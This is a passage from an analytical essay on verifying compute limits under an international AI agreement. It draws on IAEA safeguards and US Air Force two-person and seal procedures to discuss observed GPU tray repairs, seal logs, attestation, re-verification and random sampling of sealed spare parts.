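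The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see or do but still lets them verify what they came to check. NNSA, the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, lists the IAEA's obligations in *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021). The IAEA must arrange managed access when a state asks for it, protect the state's confidential information, and give the state a chance to answer questions. The protocol does not let a state use managed access to prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

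Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can put away papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors who still had questions about an object could ask for a photograph of it, but the host took the picture.

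### Both kinds of escort at one rack

A data center under an AI agreement would need both kinds of escort during the same repair. The verifier's observer would watch the technician, and the operator's escort would watch the observer. Replacing one GPU tray would then involve at least three people, or at least four if the verifier sent two observers, as the Air Force would.

Model weights are probably the easier secret to protect, because nobody can read them by looking at a tray. The operator could wipe the GPUs' memory and remove the storage drives before the observer arrived, much as NIST recommends for repairers without clearances. But wiping the memory would also destroy evidence of what the machine had been running, and the verifier might object if it wanted that evidence. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what to save and who could examine it.

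Designs are harder to hide. An engineer looking into an open rack can learn how the operator connects, powers and cools its chips. The operator could cover the neighbouring racks and turn off nearby screens. But if the agreement limits how chips connect to one another, the operator could hardly cover the network ports, because the verifier needs to see the connections that the operator would like to hide.

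The observer's skill makes this conflict worse. An experienced hardware engineer is most likely to notice an unfamiliar component, but would also learn the most from a rival's equipment. A less skilled observer would be safer to admit, but might be unable to judge the work they were watching, as Microsoft's escorts were.

Engineers from a third country might be acceptable to both sides, at least for routine repairs. States can already object to particular IAEA inspectors, and an operator could have a similar right as long as it didn't reject everyone competent. Observers could leave their phones outside and let the operator check their notes for unrelated secrets before leaving. A good engineer could still remember a clever design, so the operator would be accepting some risk.

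The operator's escort could also keep the observer from seeing part of a repair, even if the escort is sincere. For example, the escort might ask the observer to step back for a minute because a confidential label is showing, and the technician might move a cable in the meantime. The simplest rule would be for the technician to stop whenever the observer can't see. If work continues, the verifier should treat that minute as unobserved access and check the rack again. That would give the operator a good reason to cover its labels before the visit.

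### What an observer can judge by eye

Even an expert with a clear view can judge some repairs much better than others.

| Task | What a competent observer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a GPU tray | Which tray came out, which went in, and where the old one went | Whether the new tray's chips and firmware match its label |
| Moving a network cable | Which two ports it connects | Any electronics inside its plugs, and how the network's software routes traffic |
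| Replacing a memory module or drive | The slot, and the markings on the part | What the part contains |
| Replacing a fan or power supply | Whether the technician touched anything else | The firmware that some of these parts carry |
| Updating firmware | The connection of a laptop or the start of an update | What the update changed |
| Repairing a circuit board | Which visible components the technician replaced | The board's inner layers and the insides of its chips |

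Observers are good at tracking where things go and what connects to what, and they need no special equipment to do it. This makes them very useful under an agreement that limits the number of chips or the wiring between them.

Observers can also catch acts that leave no trace. If a technician plugs in a drive, copies data and removes the drive, an inspection the next day could find every part in its proper place. An observer at the rack would have a fair chance of seeing the drive.

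Watching someone update firmware is much less informative, for the same reason that Microsoft's escorts struggled. The observer sees a progress bar, which could look the same during a harmful update. The observer can still preserve evidence for the verifier by keeping a copy of the update file and a full log of the session, which specialists can examine later. Erickson said that escorting allowed for "a recording and a witness", and the recording may be more valuable here. The verifier could also require technicians to use a diagnostic laptop that stays sealed on site between repairs, which adapts the rule for classified rooms to a different purpose.

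A record of this kind is harder to make for hardware. Close photographs of both sides of a board would let an expert look for extra components, but they would show only the surface. Specialists would have to test a chip before or after the repair to find out whether it matches its label. The observer's part in those tests is to make sure that the tray the specialists examined is the one that goes into the rack.

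## Seals and the log of their replacement

When the observer leaves after a repair, the verifier has to rely on a new seal. The seal is useful only if the verifier knows which seal it is, who applied it and when, and what happened to the seal it replaced. The seal log contains this information. It records the time, place and names whenever a seal is issued, applied, checked, removed or destroyed.

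People can easily put too much trust in the seal itself. Many kinds of seal have failed vulnerability tests. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, Weichselbraun's ethnographic study of the IAEA, reports that the agency's technicians consider its metal seal robust because nobody has defeated it so far. Other experts object that a successful defeat is by definition one that nobody detects. The study also quotes specialists at Argonne National Laboratory, who think that a modest seal can provide excellent security with good procedures, and that a sophisticated seal used poorly may be "worse than useless" if people naively trust it.

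### From issue to destruction

Those procedures start before anyone applies the seal, because someone with a spare could open a rack, close it again with a genuine seal, and leave only a wrong number as evidence. The U.S. Air Force (2023) therefore requires that the people who install seals are not the ones who store and account for them. An installer who takes an extra seal then needs a storekeeper to hide the shortage. The same controls cover the dies that press a mark into soft metal seals, since anyone with a die could make more seals.

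The Air Force's strictest public rules on seals apply to the door at missile launch control points that one person may watch alone during maintenance. The maintenance team gets its seals daily, and nobody may keep unused ones on site. An intruder would therefore find no spare seal to put on the door, and someone should notice a missing seal within about a day instead of at the next inventory.

The team must also confirm the seal's serial number with someone off site, such as the crew of another launch control point, both when it seals the door and when it deliberately breaks the seal. The people at the door do not control this second record, so if they later replaced the seal and rewrote their own log, the two records would not match. These rules apply only to that door, but they are probably the most useful ones for a data center to copy.

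The U.S. Air Force allows only a two-person team to install one of its seals or verify that it is intact, and it requires a check immediately after installation. A loose seal is easy to fix at that point, but if an inspector found it three months later, nobody could tell whether it had been installed carelessly or tampered with. The U.S. Air Force instruction of 2013 also required maintenance staff and aircrews to be trained to recognise the seals' markings or serial numbers, so that people who pass a seal every day have some chance of noticing a wrong one.

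The seal is then inspected periodically for as long as it is in place. On aircraft, staff normally check seals before and after any work in the immediate area, which narrows down when a break happened and who was nearby. A data center could do the same with the racks on either side of a repair. The checks would take the observers a few minutes and would stop a technician from using the authorised opening of one rack as cover for opening an adjacent one without authorisation.

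Staff destroy the distinctive markings on soft metal seals after use, and the Air Force controls the disposal of tamper indicators, including their residue. The log lists a used seal's number as removed, so the seal can't simply go back on a door, but its parts might help someone make a copy. Training seals must look different from real ones for a similar reason.

The IAEA does more to make each seal identifiable. Its metal seal is a button about three-quarters of an inch across, made of a body and a cap. According to Weichselbraun, the manufacturer stamps a six-digit number on the outside, then technicians at a laboratory near Vienna drop molten solder inside the cap and scratch it by hand. At headquarters, other technicians photograph the scratches and enter them in a database. They receive 500 seals a week and usually need three days to register them.

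An inspector threads a wire through the item and the seal's body, ties a knot, snaps on the cap and writes down the seal's number and location. The seal may stay there for up to three years. An inspector then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where technicians open it and compare the scratches inside with the photograph. Inspectors use the number on the outside to look up the seal. The scratches are meant to expose a copy, since a forger couldn't see them without opening the seal.

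Inspectors can also make mistakes when they attach seals. They often work in gloves and heat, and the technicians in Vienna have an error code for a badly tied knot. If the technicians find a slip knot, they can no longer rely on the seal, even if nobody at the facility touched it. A verifier at a data center would have to expect some mistakes of its own and avoid blaming the operator for them.

### Accidental and unexplained breaks

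The Air Force does not require a mishap report when someone accidentally breaks a seal during authorised work. If staff find an unexplained broken seal, or one with signs of tampering, they must investigate, keep control of the weapon system until they resolve the matter, and check the system. They may reseal it only if satisfied with its integrity.

This distinction is sensible inside one organisation. If every snagged wire led to an investigation, technicians would have a reason to hide accidents, and investigators would have less time for the breaks that matter. But an outside verifier can't take the operator's word that a break was accidental. It could accept that explanation when its own observer saw the break or its own camera recorded it, and otherwise treat the break as unexplained. Either way, the break should go in the log.

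The response also depends on what the seal protected. Weichselbraun reports that if a doubtful seal was on a box of inspection equipment overnight, the inspector might only reset the equipment's databases. If it was on a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector would review camera footage, ask the operator about accidental damage, and perhaps arrange an urgent visit to recount the material. Similarly, in a data center, a doubtful seal on a box of spare fans would matter much less than one on a rack of GPUs.

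Two episodes in Iran show that the effect of removing a seal depends on what other evidence inspectors have. A verifier may lose little knowledge if the removal is announced and an observer is present. In 2004 Iran removed seals from centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the IAEA reported that without them it could not consider its monitoring effective. In August 2005 Iran announced that it would restart a uranium conversion plant, and workers cut the seals there. The agency could still monitor the plant, although it was now operating instead of idle. The diplomatic reaction was much stronger in 2005, because Iran had placed those seals voluntarily during negotiations with European governments, but the inspectors had lost more knowledge in 2004.

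### Metal, field-verifiable and electronic seals

According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which need no power, in 2021. In another article, the IAEA gave a figure of 27,900 seals for that year, presumably because that count includes other types. Weichselbraun's figure for metal seals alone, from earlier fieldwork, is about 22,000 a year.

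A metal seal costs up to $40, of which only about $3 is for materials. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Nuclear Engineering International that examining the returned seals occupies about two IAEA staff. They said the agency uses about 18,000 seals a year, so each person would examine some 9,000, or roughly 40 per working day. The researchers also called the examination relatively subjective, since it depends partly on how a seal looks and feels.

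The main drawback for a data center is the delay. An inspector can look for obvious damage on site, but the full examination happens in Vienna. If technicians open a rack often, they may open it again before the verifier finds out whether the previous seal was sound.

*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA wanted a replacement for its metal seal that inspectors could check on the spot, partly to make their work more timely. The result is the field-verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The inspector who attaches it takes three reference photographs with a special reader. At the next visit, an inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures there and then. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025),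 this seal is gradually replacing the metal one.

Electronic seals can also record when someone opened them. The IAEA has started to replace its existing model with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. It finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

| Seal | Where the verifier checks it | How soon the result is available | What it shows about timing |
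|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | At headquarters, after removal | Once the seal has travelled back and technicians have examined it | Only that a break came after the last check |
| Field-verifiable passive | At the rack, with a reader | During the visit | Only that a break came after the last check |
| Electronic | At the rack, or remotely if it is connected | During the visit, or almost immediately if connected | The date and time of each opening |

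Electronic seals make more sense for racks that are opened often, because their price is spread over more openings. They can cost a few thousand dollars each, which is a large expense for a building with thousands of racks. But a $3,000 seal that lasted for 100 openings would cost $30 per opening, before the cost of managing it, which is in the same range as a metal seal. For racks that technicians rarely open, the field-verifiable seal is probably the better choice.

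Sandia has also built a prototype seal that turns brown where someone damages it. The change can become visible within an hour, is very obvious within 24 hours, and cannot be reversed. An ordinary camera in the room could probably detect it, which would suit a hall full of racks. However, an observer who looked at the seal ten minutes after a break might see nothing wrong.

### Whether the operator can handle the seals

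A faster check still requires someone from the verifier to be at the rack when a seal goes on or comes off. Nuclear inspectors have tried for decades to avoid some of these visits. *Application or removal of safeguards seals by facility operators* (1990), a paper from Sandia and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, considered shipments of nuclear material. An inspector would seal a cask before it left, and the operator at the other end would remove the seal on arrival. The electronic seal would record the date and time of its removal, so the inspector could come later and check the record.

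The paper also identified a weakness in this plan. A time stamp shows when a seal came off, but not which cask it came from. An operator could present an identical cask to the surveillance camera and open the real one out of view. The paper proposed connecting the seal to the camera system just before removal, so that the recording showed the seal's number and status, and making it impossible to connect a seal that was out of view. Alternatively, the inspector could attach a second seal to the cask only as an identity tag. The unsealed cask would then have to stay under surveillance until the inspector arrived.

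The paper also allowed operators to apply seals, as long as an inspector verified that the seals had been applied correctly before anyone removed them. If an inspector had already checked the contents, the cask had to stay under surveillance until the operator sealed it. In both arrangements, an inspector handles or checks the seal at one end of the journey.

According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a 2017 Sandia paper, the IAEA allows operators to apply seals or remove them, but not both. The paper's summary does not give a reason, but one seems clear. If the same operator applied and removed a seal, no inspector would have seen it on the item, and nearly everything the IAEA knew about the seal would come from the operator it was checking.

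Sweden's plan for its spent nuclear fuel makes this rule hard to follow. An encapsulation plant will seal the fuel in canisters and send them in transport casks to an underground repository. Staff will have to put safeguards seals on the casks before they leave, then verify and remove the seals when they arrive. This will happen about once a day for several decades, and 250 shipments a year would come to 7,500 in 30 years. If operators can do only one of the two jobs, inspectors have to be continuously present at one or both sites. The 2017 paper therefore called for seals that an operator could apply, verify and remove with the IAEA's approval, and suggested that they could save inspectors' time elsewhere too.

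Nobody can re-verify a canister after its seal has come off and it has gone underground. This gives Sweden an unusually strong practical reason to trust operators with seals, even though it has less room for error than usual.

Data centers have the same practical reason to let operators handle seals, since repairs are frequent, but they have more room for error. A verifier that doubts a seal can reopen the rack and inspect it. The inspection could reveal an extra chip or a moved cable that was still there, though it would not reveal everything the machines had computed in the meantime. In this respect, the case is stronger for racks than for buried fuel.

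A camera can follow an unsealed cask across a reception hall fairly easily, because the cask is large and little can be done to it without opening it. An unsealed rack is harder to watch because it has hundreds of small parts within reach. If the operator removed a seal at three in the morning for an urgent repair and the observer arrived at eight, the verifier would have five hours of video in which someone's back hid the work. Letting the operator apply the seal looks more promising. The observer could watch the repair and leave while the machine ran its tests, and the operator could close and seal the rack under a camera once the machine passed. An observer would then check that seal before the next opening.

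Since 2017 the technology has advanced more than the repository. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that the Swedish project was still in licensing, with construction of the encapsulation plant expected to begin in 2028, so daily sealing there is still years away. Finland is ahead of Sweden, and the IAEA expected the Finnish encapsulation plant to start operating by early 2026. The IAEA and the European Commission have also built a prototype data system to help verify the Finnish facilities in near real time.

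The IAEA can now sometimes avoid sealing each cask by using a laser curtain, which detects anyone or anything that enters a defined storage area. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. The curtain works well where casks sit undisturbed, but in a busy data hall it would go off whenever a technician walked in. It would be more useful around a storeroom of spare parts or a row of machines that the operator had agreed to leave alone.

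Better seals and laser curtains make it less necessary for an operator to do both jobs, because an inspector can learn more from each visit or cover many items with one device. They do not settle whether an operator should be allowed to do both.

### A log for one GPU tray

The log below records an imaginary tray swap in which the verifier keeps both jobs. The swap uses the Air Force's controls, but the storekeeper, the off-site office and the two observers all work for the verifier. The operator's technician does the repair. The replacement is a sealed spare, a part the verifier has checked in advance and kept under seal until needed.

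| Time | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | The storekeeper issues seals 6031 and 6032 to the observers, who have no others | The observers have two seals to account for |
| 09:10 | The observers find seal 4107 intact on rack 12, and the off-site office confirms the number | There is no sign that anyone has opened the rack since the last check |
| 09:14 | The observers remove seal 4107 and report the break to the off-site office | The opening begins |
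| 09:20 | They find seal 5220 intact on the spare's case, confirm the number off site and remove it | The spare is the tray that the verifier tested |
| 09:48 | The technician finishes replacing tray A with tray B, and the observers check the serial numbers and cables | Tray B is in the rack, with the agreed connections |
| 09:55 | The observers seal tray A in a case with seal 6032 and confirm the number off site | The old tray's working chips are accounted for |
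| 10:02 | They close rack 12 with seal 6031, check and photograph it, and confirm the number off site | The opening ends after 48 minutes |
| 17:00 | They return seals 4107 and 5220 to the storekeeper, who examines and destroys them | Nobody still has the used seals |

The log limits the verifier's uncertainty to those 48 minutes, when competent observers were watching. The verifier relies on what they saw, because the log alone can't show that the technician did nothing wrong.

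The off-site confirmations need a channel that the operator can't alter, because the operator probably runs the building's phones and network. This swap also adds to the workload by leaving two used seals to examine on the same day and a third when someone opens tray A's case. At three per swap, about 5,700 swaps a year would produce as many used seals as the IAEA's 2021 total for passive seals.

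Now suppose the 10:02 entry is missing. The observers were hurrying to another repair, and nobody took the photographs or called the off-site office. Thirty days later, an inspector finds seal 6031 on rack 12. It is genuine and undamaged, and it is one of the two seals the storekeeper issued on the morning of the repair.

The verifier still knows that seal 4107 was intact at 09:10, that the spare had passed its tests, and that tray B was in the rack at 09:48. But it no longer knows when the rack was closed. Someone may have applied seal 6031 at 10:02, after the rack had been open for 48 minutes, or the rack may have stood open for up to 30 days, with no observer there for most of that time. The verifier therefore can't conclude that tray B and the cables stayed in place, or that nobody added anything.

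The observers may clearly remember closing the rack at about ten. The verifier might believe them, since they are its own staff, but their memory would be weak evidence in a dispute with the operator. The missing entry also hurts an honest operator, who cannot use the log to show that the rack was closed.

Other records might fill the gap. An electronic seal would have stored its own closing time, and footage from a camera facing the rack might show the observers applying the seal and nobody touching it afterwards. Without such a record, an intact seal is not enough, and someone has to reopen rack 12 and check its contents.

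## Re-verification after a part has been swapped

Reopening rack 12 to find out what it contains is an example of re-verification, which may follow either an opening or a break in continuity of knowledge. The verifier checks whether anyone has altered the machine. This is easy to confuse with the test at the end of a repair, when a technician runs a demanding program and looks for errors, overheating or slow connections to find out whether the machine works.

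An altered tray would probably pass the technician's test, because an operator who altered it would want it to work. A tray that fails usually has a bad part or a loose cable. NIST's check that security controls still function after maintenance is more useful, but it also tests only whether something works.

### What the IAEA does when seals and cameras fail

The Fukushima Dai-ichi accident of March 2011 is an extreme case of lost continuity of knowledge. Murray, Persin and colleagues (2021), in *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi*, describe how the IAEA's cameras lost power and its inspectors could not reach the seals on the reactor cores. The agency could no longer be sure of any of the site's 14,633 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods).

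The IAEA calls this an anomaly, an unusual condition that limits its ability to conclude that nobody has diverted material. Inspectors would normally have verified the material again, but they could not enter the site for seven months. During that time the agency studied satellite images and public information, and did extra inspections elsewhere in Japan. The extra inspections make sense because diverted fuel has to go somewhere. A verifier that lost track of a hundred GPUs could likewise inspect the operator's other buildings more closely.

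When inspectors returned in October 2011, they still couldn't re-verify the fuel in the storage ponds, even in the less damaged buildings. They installed new cameras, replaced seals where possible, and kept the unverified fuel under surveillance. The IAEA describes this as a way to "freeze" material until someone can measure it. These measures didn't show what had happened since March, but they stopped the gap in monitoring from growing. Similarly, an observer who found a doubtful seal on a rack at night could add a new seal and a camera, and leave the full check until morning.

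Inspectors needed up to four years to re-verify the accessible fuel, about 70% of the total, because they had to wait for cranes and handling machines to work again. By 2021 they had re-verified over 80%. The rest was in two damaged ponds and three melted cores. Re-verification at a data center should never take nearly as long, but it could be held up in a similar way if the only people or instruments able to check a tray were elsewhere.

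Inspectors normally check spent fuel by looking for the glow it produces in water, but rubble hid the glow on some of the recovered assemblies. They screened every assembly with a new viewing device, then used a radiation detector on those whose glow was hidden. Deposits also covered the serial numbers of some fresh assemblies, so inspectors tested these for uranium-235 instead.

Murray and colleagues consider such substitutes equivalent to the normal checks. That seems reasonable for fuel, where the main worry is that some of it is missing. It would be less reasonable for GPUs, because showing that a tray holds eight working chips does not show that they are the same eight the verifier already knew. The inspectors also had help from the plant's operator, TEPCO, which gave them radiation surveys, video from its robots and advance notice of work. One of TEPCO's staff is a co-author of the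 paper.

The depth of a nuclear check depends on what inspectors are looking for. Inspectors can find missing items by counting, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They can tell whether an item has lost some of its material by weighing it and measuring its radiation, with an uncertainty of 1–10%. For smaller discrepancies, they send samples to a laboratory, which can reduce the uncertainty to 0.1–1%. A data center needs a similar range of checks, since anyone can count trays in a few minutes, but finding an altered chip inside one might require a laboratory.

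### Refuelling a reactor

A planned refuelling is closer to a tray swap. Most reactors under safeguards run for 12 to 18 months between refuellings. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide for reactor designers, the core of a light-water reactor usually stays sealed for that whole period. Inspectors prefer to put the seals above the reactor vessel, on a slab or shield that the operator has to move to reach the fuel.

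Fresh fuel usually arrives in containers under an IAEA seal. An inspector cuts the seal, watches the operator's staff unload the fuel, and counts and identifies each assembly. Before the core opens, the inspector may add a temporary camera in case the usual one fails. If inspectors attend the refuelling, they count the assemblies in the core, check their glow and, if they can, read their identification numbers. Once the operator closes the core, an inspector seals it again.

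The operator's staff do all the handling, but the inspectors know what went in and what was there at the end. A data center could follow the same sequence, with a sealed spare part in place of the fresh fuel. This is easier at a reactor, because the operator plans the opening well in advance and a core holds only a few hundred large items (between 400 and 764 assemblies in the loaded cores at Fukushima).

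Some plants can take a fuel assembly apart to replace a single rod. This concerns the IAEA because inspectors can then no longer treat the assembly as one unchanging item. A GPU tray has the same weakness because it keeps its serial number when a workshop replaces one chip. The verifier therefore has to record every chip or seal the tray's cover.

### How a weapon part regains its certification

The U.S. Air Force (2020) requires staff to decertify a critical component after anyone connects it to uncertified equipment, even if it shows no sign of damage. A critical component is one that could weaken the safety or control of a nuclear weapon if someone tampered with it. The rule makes sense for electronics because a connection can change a part's software without leaving a visible mark. A verifier could similarly stop trusting a spare tray after someone plugs it into an unapproved test bench.

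A decertified part must pass a procedure the U.S. Air Force calls OPCERT before it goes back into use. OPCERT combines a repair test with re-verification, as staff check that the part works as its certified design requires and that they have dealt with all credible threats. Every critical component goes through OPCERT before installation and again whenever two-person control has lapsed.

Staff also cover the component's label while the component is uncertified. An older instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Critical Components* (1993), let them cover or remove the label. Labels help honest technicians avoid installing the wrong part, but a verifier couldn't rely on labels that the operator's staff control.

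How much needs recertifying depends on the repair. The aircraft stays certified after staff fix a purely mechanical problem with loading a weapon, such as a badly adjusted bomb rack, but they must certify it again if they replace or reinstall a component of its nuclear system. A verifier could similarly require a proper check for parts that can compute, store data or connect to the network, such as a GPU tray or a fan with its own firmware. A quick look might be enough after a technician replaces a plain fan.

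### Four checks on a repaired rack

To check tray B in rack 12, for example, the verifier needs to establish which tray it is, how the technician has connected it, whether anyone has physically altered it, and what firmware it runs.

Identity is the quickest to check. The verifier compares the serial numbers with the log and requests an attestation from each GPU. Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs contain a secret key installed at the factory. The verifier sends a new random number, and the GPU uses its key to sign the number together with measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the manufacturer. The new number prevents the operator from replaying an old signed response.

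A valid answer shows that something holding that chip's key has just replied. If the request travels over the operator's network, the chip could be in another building. Timing the reply helps only a little, since a signal in optical fibre can travel 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond. It would be better for an observer to connect the verifier's own device directly to the tray. The verifier should also query every GPU in the hall at about the same time. Nuclear inspectors sometimes inspect several sites at once because a state could borrow fuel from one to fill a gap at another, and an operator could do the same with trays.

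The larger weakness is that someone might extract the key, as Scher and Thiergart feared. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors, using physical access to the memory and equipment costing less than $1,000. They could then forge attestations, including in systems where a processor attests to the GPUs attached to it. They did not extract the GPUs' own keys. Intel considers this kind of physical attack outside the scope of its protections. That may be acceptable to a customer renting a server from a cloud company it trusts, but a verifier has to guard against the building's owner. Attestation is therefore good at detecting a careless substitution but less reliable against a capable state.

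The configuration check compares the parts and cables in the rack with the layout that the operator has declared. Nuclear inspectors similarly walk through a plant with its building plans and look for features that are not on them. In rack 12, the observers would count the trays, follow each cable to both ends, and use the network switches to identify the device detected at each port. They could also try to send data quickly between groups of chips that the agreement requires to be separate. The operator's software could block the data during the test and allow it later, so the observers would still need to follow the cables.

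This check is probably the most valuable one under an agreement that limits how chips are connected, since a single extra cable could break the limit. It would miss electronics hidden inside a plug, and it becomes tedious when a rack has hundreds of cables. Before the repair, the observers could seal the bundles that the technician doesn't need to touch, and afterwards check only those seals and the loose cables. The IAEA similarly recommends storing fresh fuel so that inspectors can verify and seal one group at a time without disturbing the others.

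Physical integrity is harder to verify. Weighing a tray would expose a missing GPU and its heavy heat sink, but an added chip might weigh only one gram on a 30-kilogram tray. Ordinary differences in screws and thermal paste could hide it. Photographs and X-rays are more informative if the verifier has a trusted tray of the same version for comparison. They can show extra components and unexpected wiring inside a circuit board, but can also raise false alarms because manufacturers sometimes change the supplier of a small part.

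Neither method would reliably show a change inside a chip, because the features are too small. Specialists would have to remove the layers one by one under a microscope, which destroys the chip. Even then, they would need to know what the chip should look like, and the manufacturer may refuse to share its design with either side.

Firmware is the last thing to check. A GPU's attestation includes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, which the verifier can compare with that of an approved version. A match shows that the versions are the same, but not that the approved version is harmless. For critical weapons software, the U.S. Air Force has a team independent of the developers look for unintended functions, especially malicious ones. A verifier could have each firmware version reviewed this way once, then rely on fingerprints to check individual trays.

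The tray also carries firmware in its management controller, network ports and sometimes its power supplies, and some of these parts may be unable to give a trustworthy report. If compromised firmware reports on itself, it can include the fingerprint that the verifier expects. Reading the memory chip with an outside device is more reliable. The verifier could also overwrite the chip with an approved copy, but should copy the old contents first because overwriting would erase any evidence of tampering.

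The times in this table are rough estimates for a trained team with its equipment ready.

| Check | Time for one tray | What the operator might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and attestation | 5–10 minutes | Which chips it owns |
| Parts and cables | 10–30 minutes | How it connects its chips |
| Weighing and photographs | 15–30 minutes | The layout of the tray |
| X-rays | Several hours | Details of the boards, which may belong to the manufacturer |
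| Taking chips apart | Days or weeks | The manufacturer's chip designs |
| Firmware fingerprints | 5–10 minutes | Which versions it runs |
| Analysis of a new firmware version | Weeks or months | Any firmware it wrote itself |

The checks on identity, cables and firmware fingerprints would add about 20 to 50 minutes to a repair. None of them requires access to model weights or customers' data. X-rays and laboratory work are far too slow to do while a rack is open, so the verifier would have to do them before the tray was needed.

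New firmware is more awkward, because the operator may need to install a security update within days. If the verifier takes two months to analyse it, the operator has to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched and running unapproved software. A reasonable compromise would let the operator install an urgent update immediately and give the verifier a copy. The verifier would treat the affected machines as unverified until it finished the analysis.

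If a tray fails one of these checks, the verifier shouldn't immediately accuse the operator of cheating, because the log could contain a typing error or the manufacturer could have shipped a slightly different board. As at Fukushima, the best first response is to put the tray under seal and check it more thoroughly.

### What happens to the old tray

Tray A left rack 12 in a sealed case. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still count all the tray's chips, including the broken one, so the tray should go into quarantine, a locked store for removed parts that neither side can enter alone.

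The operator will want its data destroyed before anyone else examines the tray. A GPU's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but storage drives keep theirs. If a drive encrypts everything it holds, the operator can make the data unreadable by deleting the key, but a broken drive may not respond to the command. The two sides could then record the drive's serial number and watch a machine shred it.

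The U.S. Air Force has a similar problem with devices that have carried launch or weapon codes. Staff remove any code material from a part before two-person control over it ends. If a code has passed through a device and staff cannot overwrite that code, the device stays under protection until new codes have replaced the old ones. A data center could similarly quarantine a part that it cannot erase, although model weights may stay valuable for longer than a code does.

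Wiping the tray raises the same conflict over evidence as wiping a machine before a repair. The two sides can avoid most of this conflict by storing the firmware separately from the operator's data. An observer would copy the firmware first, then the operator would erase the rest. If the operator insisted on erasing everything at once, the verifier would lose its best chance to learn whether someone tampered with the tray while it was in use.

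After that, the operator may want to return the tray to the manufacturer, which often needs it intact to find the fault or honour a warranty. When spent fuel leaves a reactor, inspectors usually identify and measure each assembly and seal the cask, and cameras record the cask until it is shipped. The IAEA also matches the sender's record of each shipment with the recipient's. A verifier would need the same kind of record from a GPU manufacturer or repair workshop, preferably with an inspector there to open the case.

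Delays in this matching could hide a lot of computing power. If a site shipped five trays a week and confirmation took 30 days, about 21 trays would be in transit at any time. With seven working GPUs on each, the verifier would be unable to locate about 150 GPUs. The verifier should therefore set a deadline for each receipt and limit the number of trays in transit.

The manufacturer may also repair tray A and sell it to someone else. Its chips would then have to enter the new owner's register under their old identities, or leave monitoring with the verifier's permission. If the tray is beyond repair, an inspector can watch its chips being crushed and mark them as destroyed. If one of their keys were used again to answer an attestation request, the verifier would know that either the destruction record was false or someone had copied the key.

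### Sealed spares and random selection

Laboratory checks become practical if the verifier does them before anything fails. The operator buys a stock of spare trays, the verifier examines them, and both sides seal them until they are needed for a repair. Both seals are necessary because the verifier worries that the operator will alter a spare, and the operator worries that the verifier will hide a listening device in one.

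The Air Force's rules for storing certified components would suit these spares well. The rules allow storage in a concrete vault or approved container inside a no-lone zone, with two locks that no one person can open alone. Motion and door detectors report separately to a remote, continuously staffed post. Alternatively, each component can be protected with an approved tamper indicator. A data center could use both methods, since a few hundred trays are much easier to guard in one storeroom than spread across a hall.

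Firmware goes out of date in storage, so a tray that has been in its case for a year may need an update before it can join the cluster. The observers would then have to install an approved version during the repair and check its fingerprint afterwards. The verifier would also need spares for every model in use, or a technician might have to choose between an unverified tray and a long wait.

The verifier can't take every spare apart, but it can examine a random sample. The IAEA often verifies nuclear material this way, measuring randomly selected items by several methods. For GPU trays, the operator would first deliver a whole batch, and both sides would seal it. They would choose which trays the verifier keeps for examination only after the batch was sealed. Once the verifier had finished examining those trays, the operator would install the others as needed.

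Neither side should control which trays are examined. Each could seal a number in an envelope before seeing the other's. They would then open the envelopes, add the numbers, and use the total as the input to an agreed program that picks the trays. An operator who wanted to alter trays would have to do it without knowing which ones the verifier would examine.

Suppose the operator delivers 100 trays, 10 of them altered, and the verifier keeps 20. The first altered tray has an 80 in 100 chance of being among the 80 the operator installs. If it is, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that the verifier gets none of the ten is therefore 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 9.5%, so the verifier would get at least one altered tray about 90% of the time.

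If only one tray is altered, the chance of catching the operator falls to 20%. Specialists can also miss an altered tray they examine. If they recognise one only half the time, the chance falls from about 90% to 66% when ten trays are altered, and from 20% to 10% when one is.

Random selection is thus much better at stopping schemes that need many altered parts, such as hiding extra chips across a hall, and is weak against a scheme that needs only one, such as a network card with a secret channel. The verifier's chances improve somewhat if the operator repeats the scheme. If the operator put one altered tray in each of ten batches, and specialists always recognised the altered trays they examined, the verifier would catch at least one about 89% of the time.

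The method can also fail if the manufacturer is cooperating with the operator. If every tray in a batch has the same alteration, comparing them with one another will not reveal it. The verifier would need trays from an independent source or the manufacturer's true design. This is a serious limitation when a state makes its own chips.

Destroying 20 trays to examine them in this way would cost $6 million, at an assumed price of $300,000 each. To reduce the cost, the verifier could X-ray all 20, take only two or three apart, and return the rest to the stock. Dismantling fewer trays would give less protection against changes inside the chips, so the two sides would have to decide how much that protection was worth. New trays are much easier to hand over than used ones because they have never held the operator's data.

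### A new network card in the monitoring equipment

The hardest part to replace may be one in the verifier's own equipment. Suppose a monitoring unit records the traffic between two groups of chips and sends a summary to the verifier, and the unit's network card fails.

The damage a compromised replacement card could do depends on the unit's design. If a separate sealed module encrypts and signs each record before passing it to the card, a compromised card can delay or lose records but can't forge them. However, network cards often have direct access to a computer's main memory, so in a badly designed unit a card might read the signing key or change a record before the unit signs it. The IAEA's strict rule for its own instruments would then cover the card, and a compromised card would make all the unit's data unusable as evidence.

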